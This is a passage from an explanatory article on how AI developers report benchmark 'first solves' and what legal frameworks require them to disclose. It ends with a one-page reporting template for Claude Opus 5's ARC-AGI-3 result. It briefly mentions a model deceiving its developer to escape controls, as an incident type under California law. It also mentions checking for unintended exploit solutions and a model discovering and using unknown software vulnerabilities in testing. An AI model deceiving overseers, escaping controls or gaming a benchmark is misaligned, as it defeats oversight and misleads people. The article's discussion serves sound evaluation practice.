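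Developers already do some of this for other benchmarks. For Toolathlon, a test of office and software work, Anthropic reported three runs per task in the Opus 5 system card and explained why its scores for older models were about three points higher than those on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard had counted runs that produced no record as failures, including 11 of 324 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran ARC-AGI-3 only once and did not include a similar note about its result.

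The law asks for more when a capability could cause serious harm. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic names two sets of rules that its compliance framework covers:

- California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They have to report critical safety incidents to the state, which can include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls outside a test designed to provoke this.
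- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it agree to send regulators a report on each of their most advanced models. Their evaluations should include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities.

The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to look for surprising capabilities, but it applies to large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Much of the detail goes to regulators, not the public. Neither set of rules would require Anthropic to explain how Opus 5 beat a puzzle game. A first solve on a cyber range is different, because it could bear directly on a risk the developer has to assess.

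### What openness costs

Publishing a trace lets other people check a claim, but it can also spoil the test. Publishing traces from the public games does little extra harm, because the games and human solutions are already online. But if Astra completed all 55 semi-private games, as its score implies, its traces amount to an answer key for them. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep data from these games, and publishing the traces would defeat the purpose of that agreement.

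Publishing the traces later would preserve most of the benefit. ARC Prize plans to release a new benchmark version about once a year, so it could publish the private traces when it retires the old set. Until then, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each trace, a short code that would reveal any later change to the file. It could also let its academic panel read a random sample of traces.

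Anthropic recommends attaching a canary string to traces that go online. This is an unusual sequence of characters that developers use to find test material and remove it from training data. Anthropic filters out documents that contain known canaries. Adding a canary takes little effort, but it works only if developers choose to filter and people who copy the trace leave the string in place.

Publishing traces from a security test can cause harm directly. While testing Astra on recent software flaws, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced this and said it was disclosing the flaws to the software's maintainers. This is a sensible compromise, because defenders can repair the flaws before attackers learn the details.

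Withholding a method doesn't justify withholding everything else. A developer can still publish how many attempts it made, how much they cost, what tools the agent had and whether people helped it, without revealing any attack code. An independent evaluator can read the full trace in confidence and state whether it supports the claim.

### A model report

A useful report on a first solve can fit on one page. An accurate headline for Opus 5 would be that it completed five public ARC-AGI-3 games that no model had completed in ARC Prize's own tests. The form below gives the conditions behind that claim.

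| Item | What to state | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems compared | Which earlier systems count, and which do not | Models that ARC Prize tested itself, not outside systems such as Retrodict |
| Set | Which tasks, and whether they are public | Five of the 25 public games |
| Runs | Number of attempts, and any selection among them | One run, at High effort |
| Harness | Memory, tools and limits | ARC Prize's minimal interface, without tools |
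| Training exposure | Whether the developer trained on the tasks or similar ones | Not disclosed, and the games were online before the training cutoff |
| Exploit check | Who looked for unintended solutions, and how | None published |
| Evidence for the strategy | Who read which traces, and what tests they ran | One LLM judge's reading of ar25, which others can check against the replay |
| What was not tested | The most important missing checks | Repeat runs, Max effort, changed rules and deleted notes |
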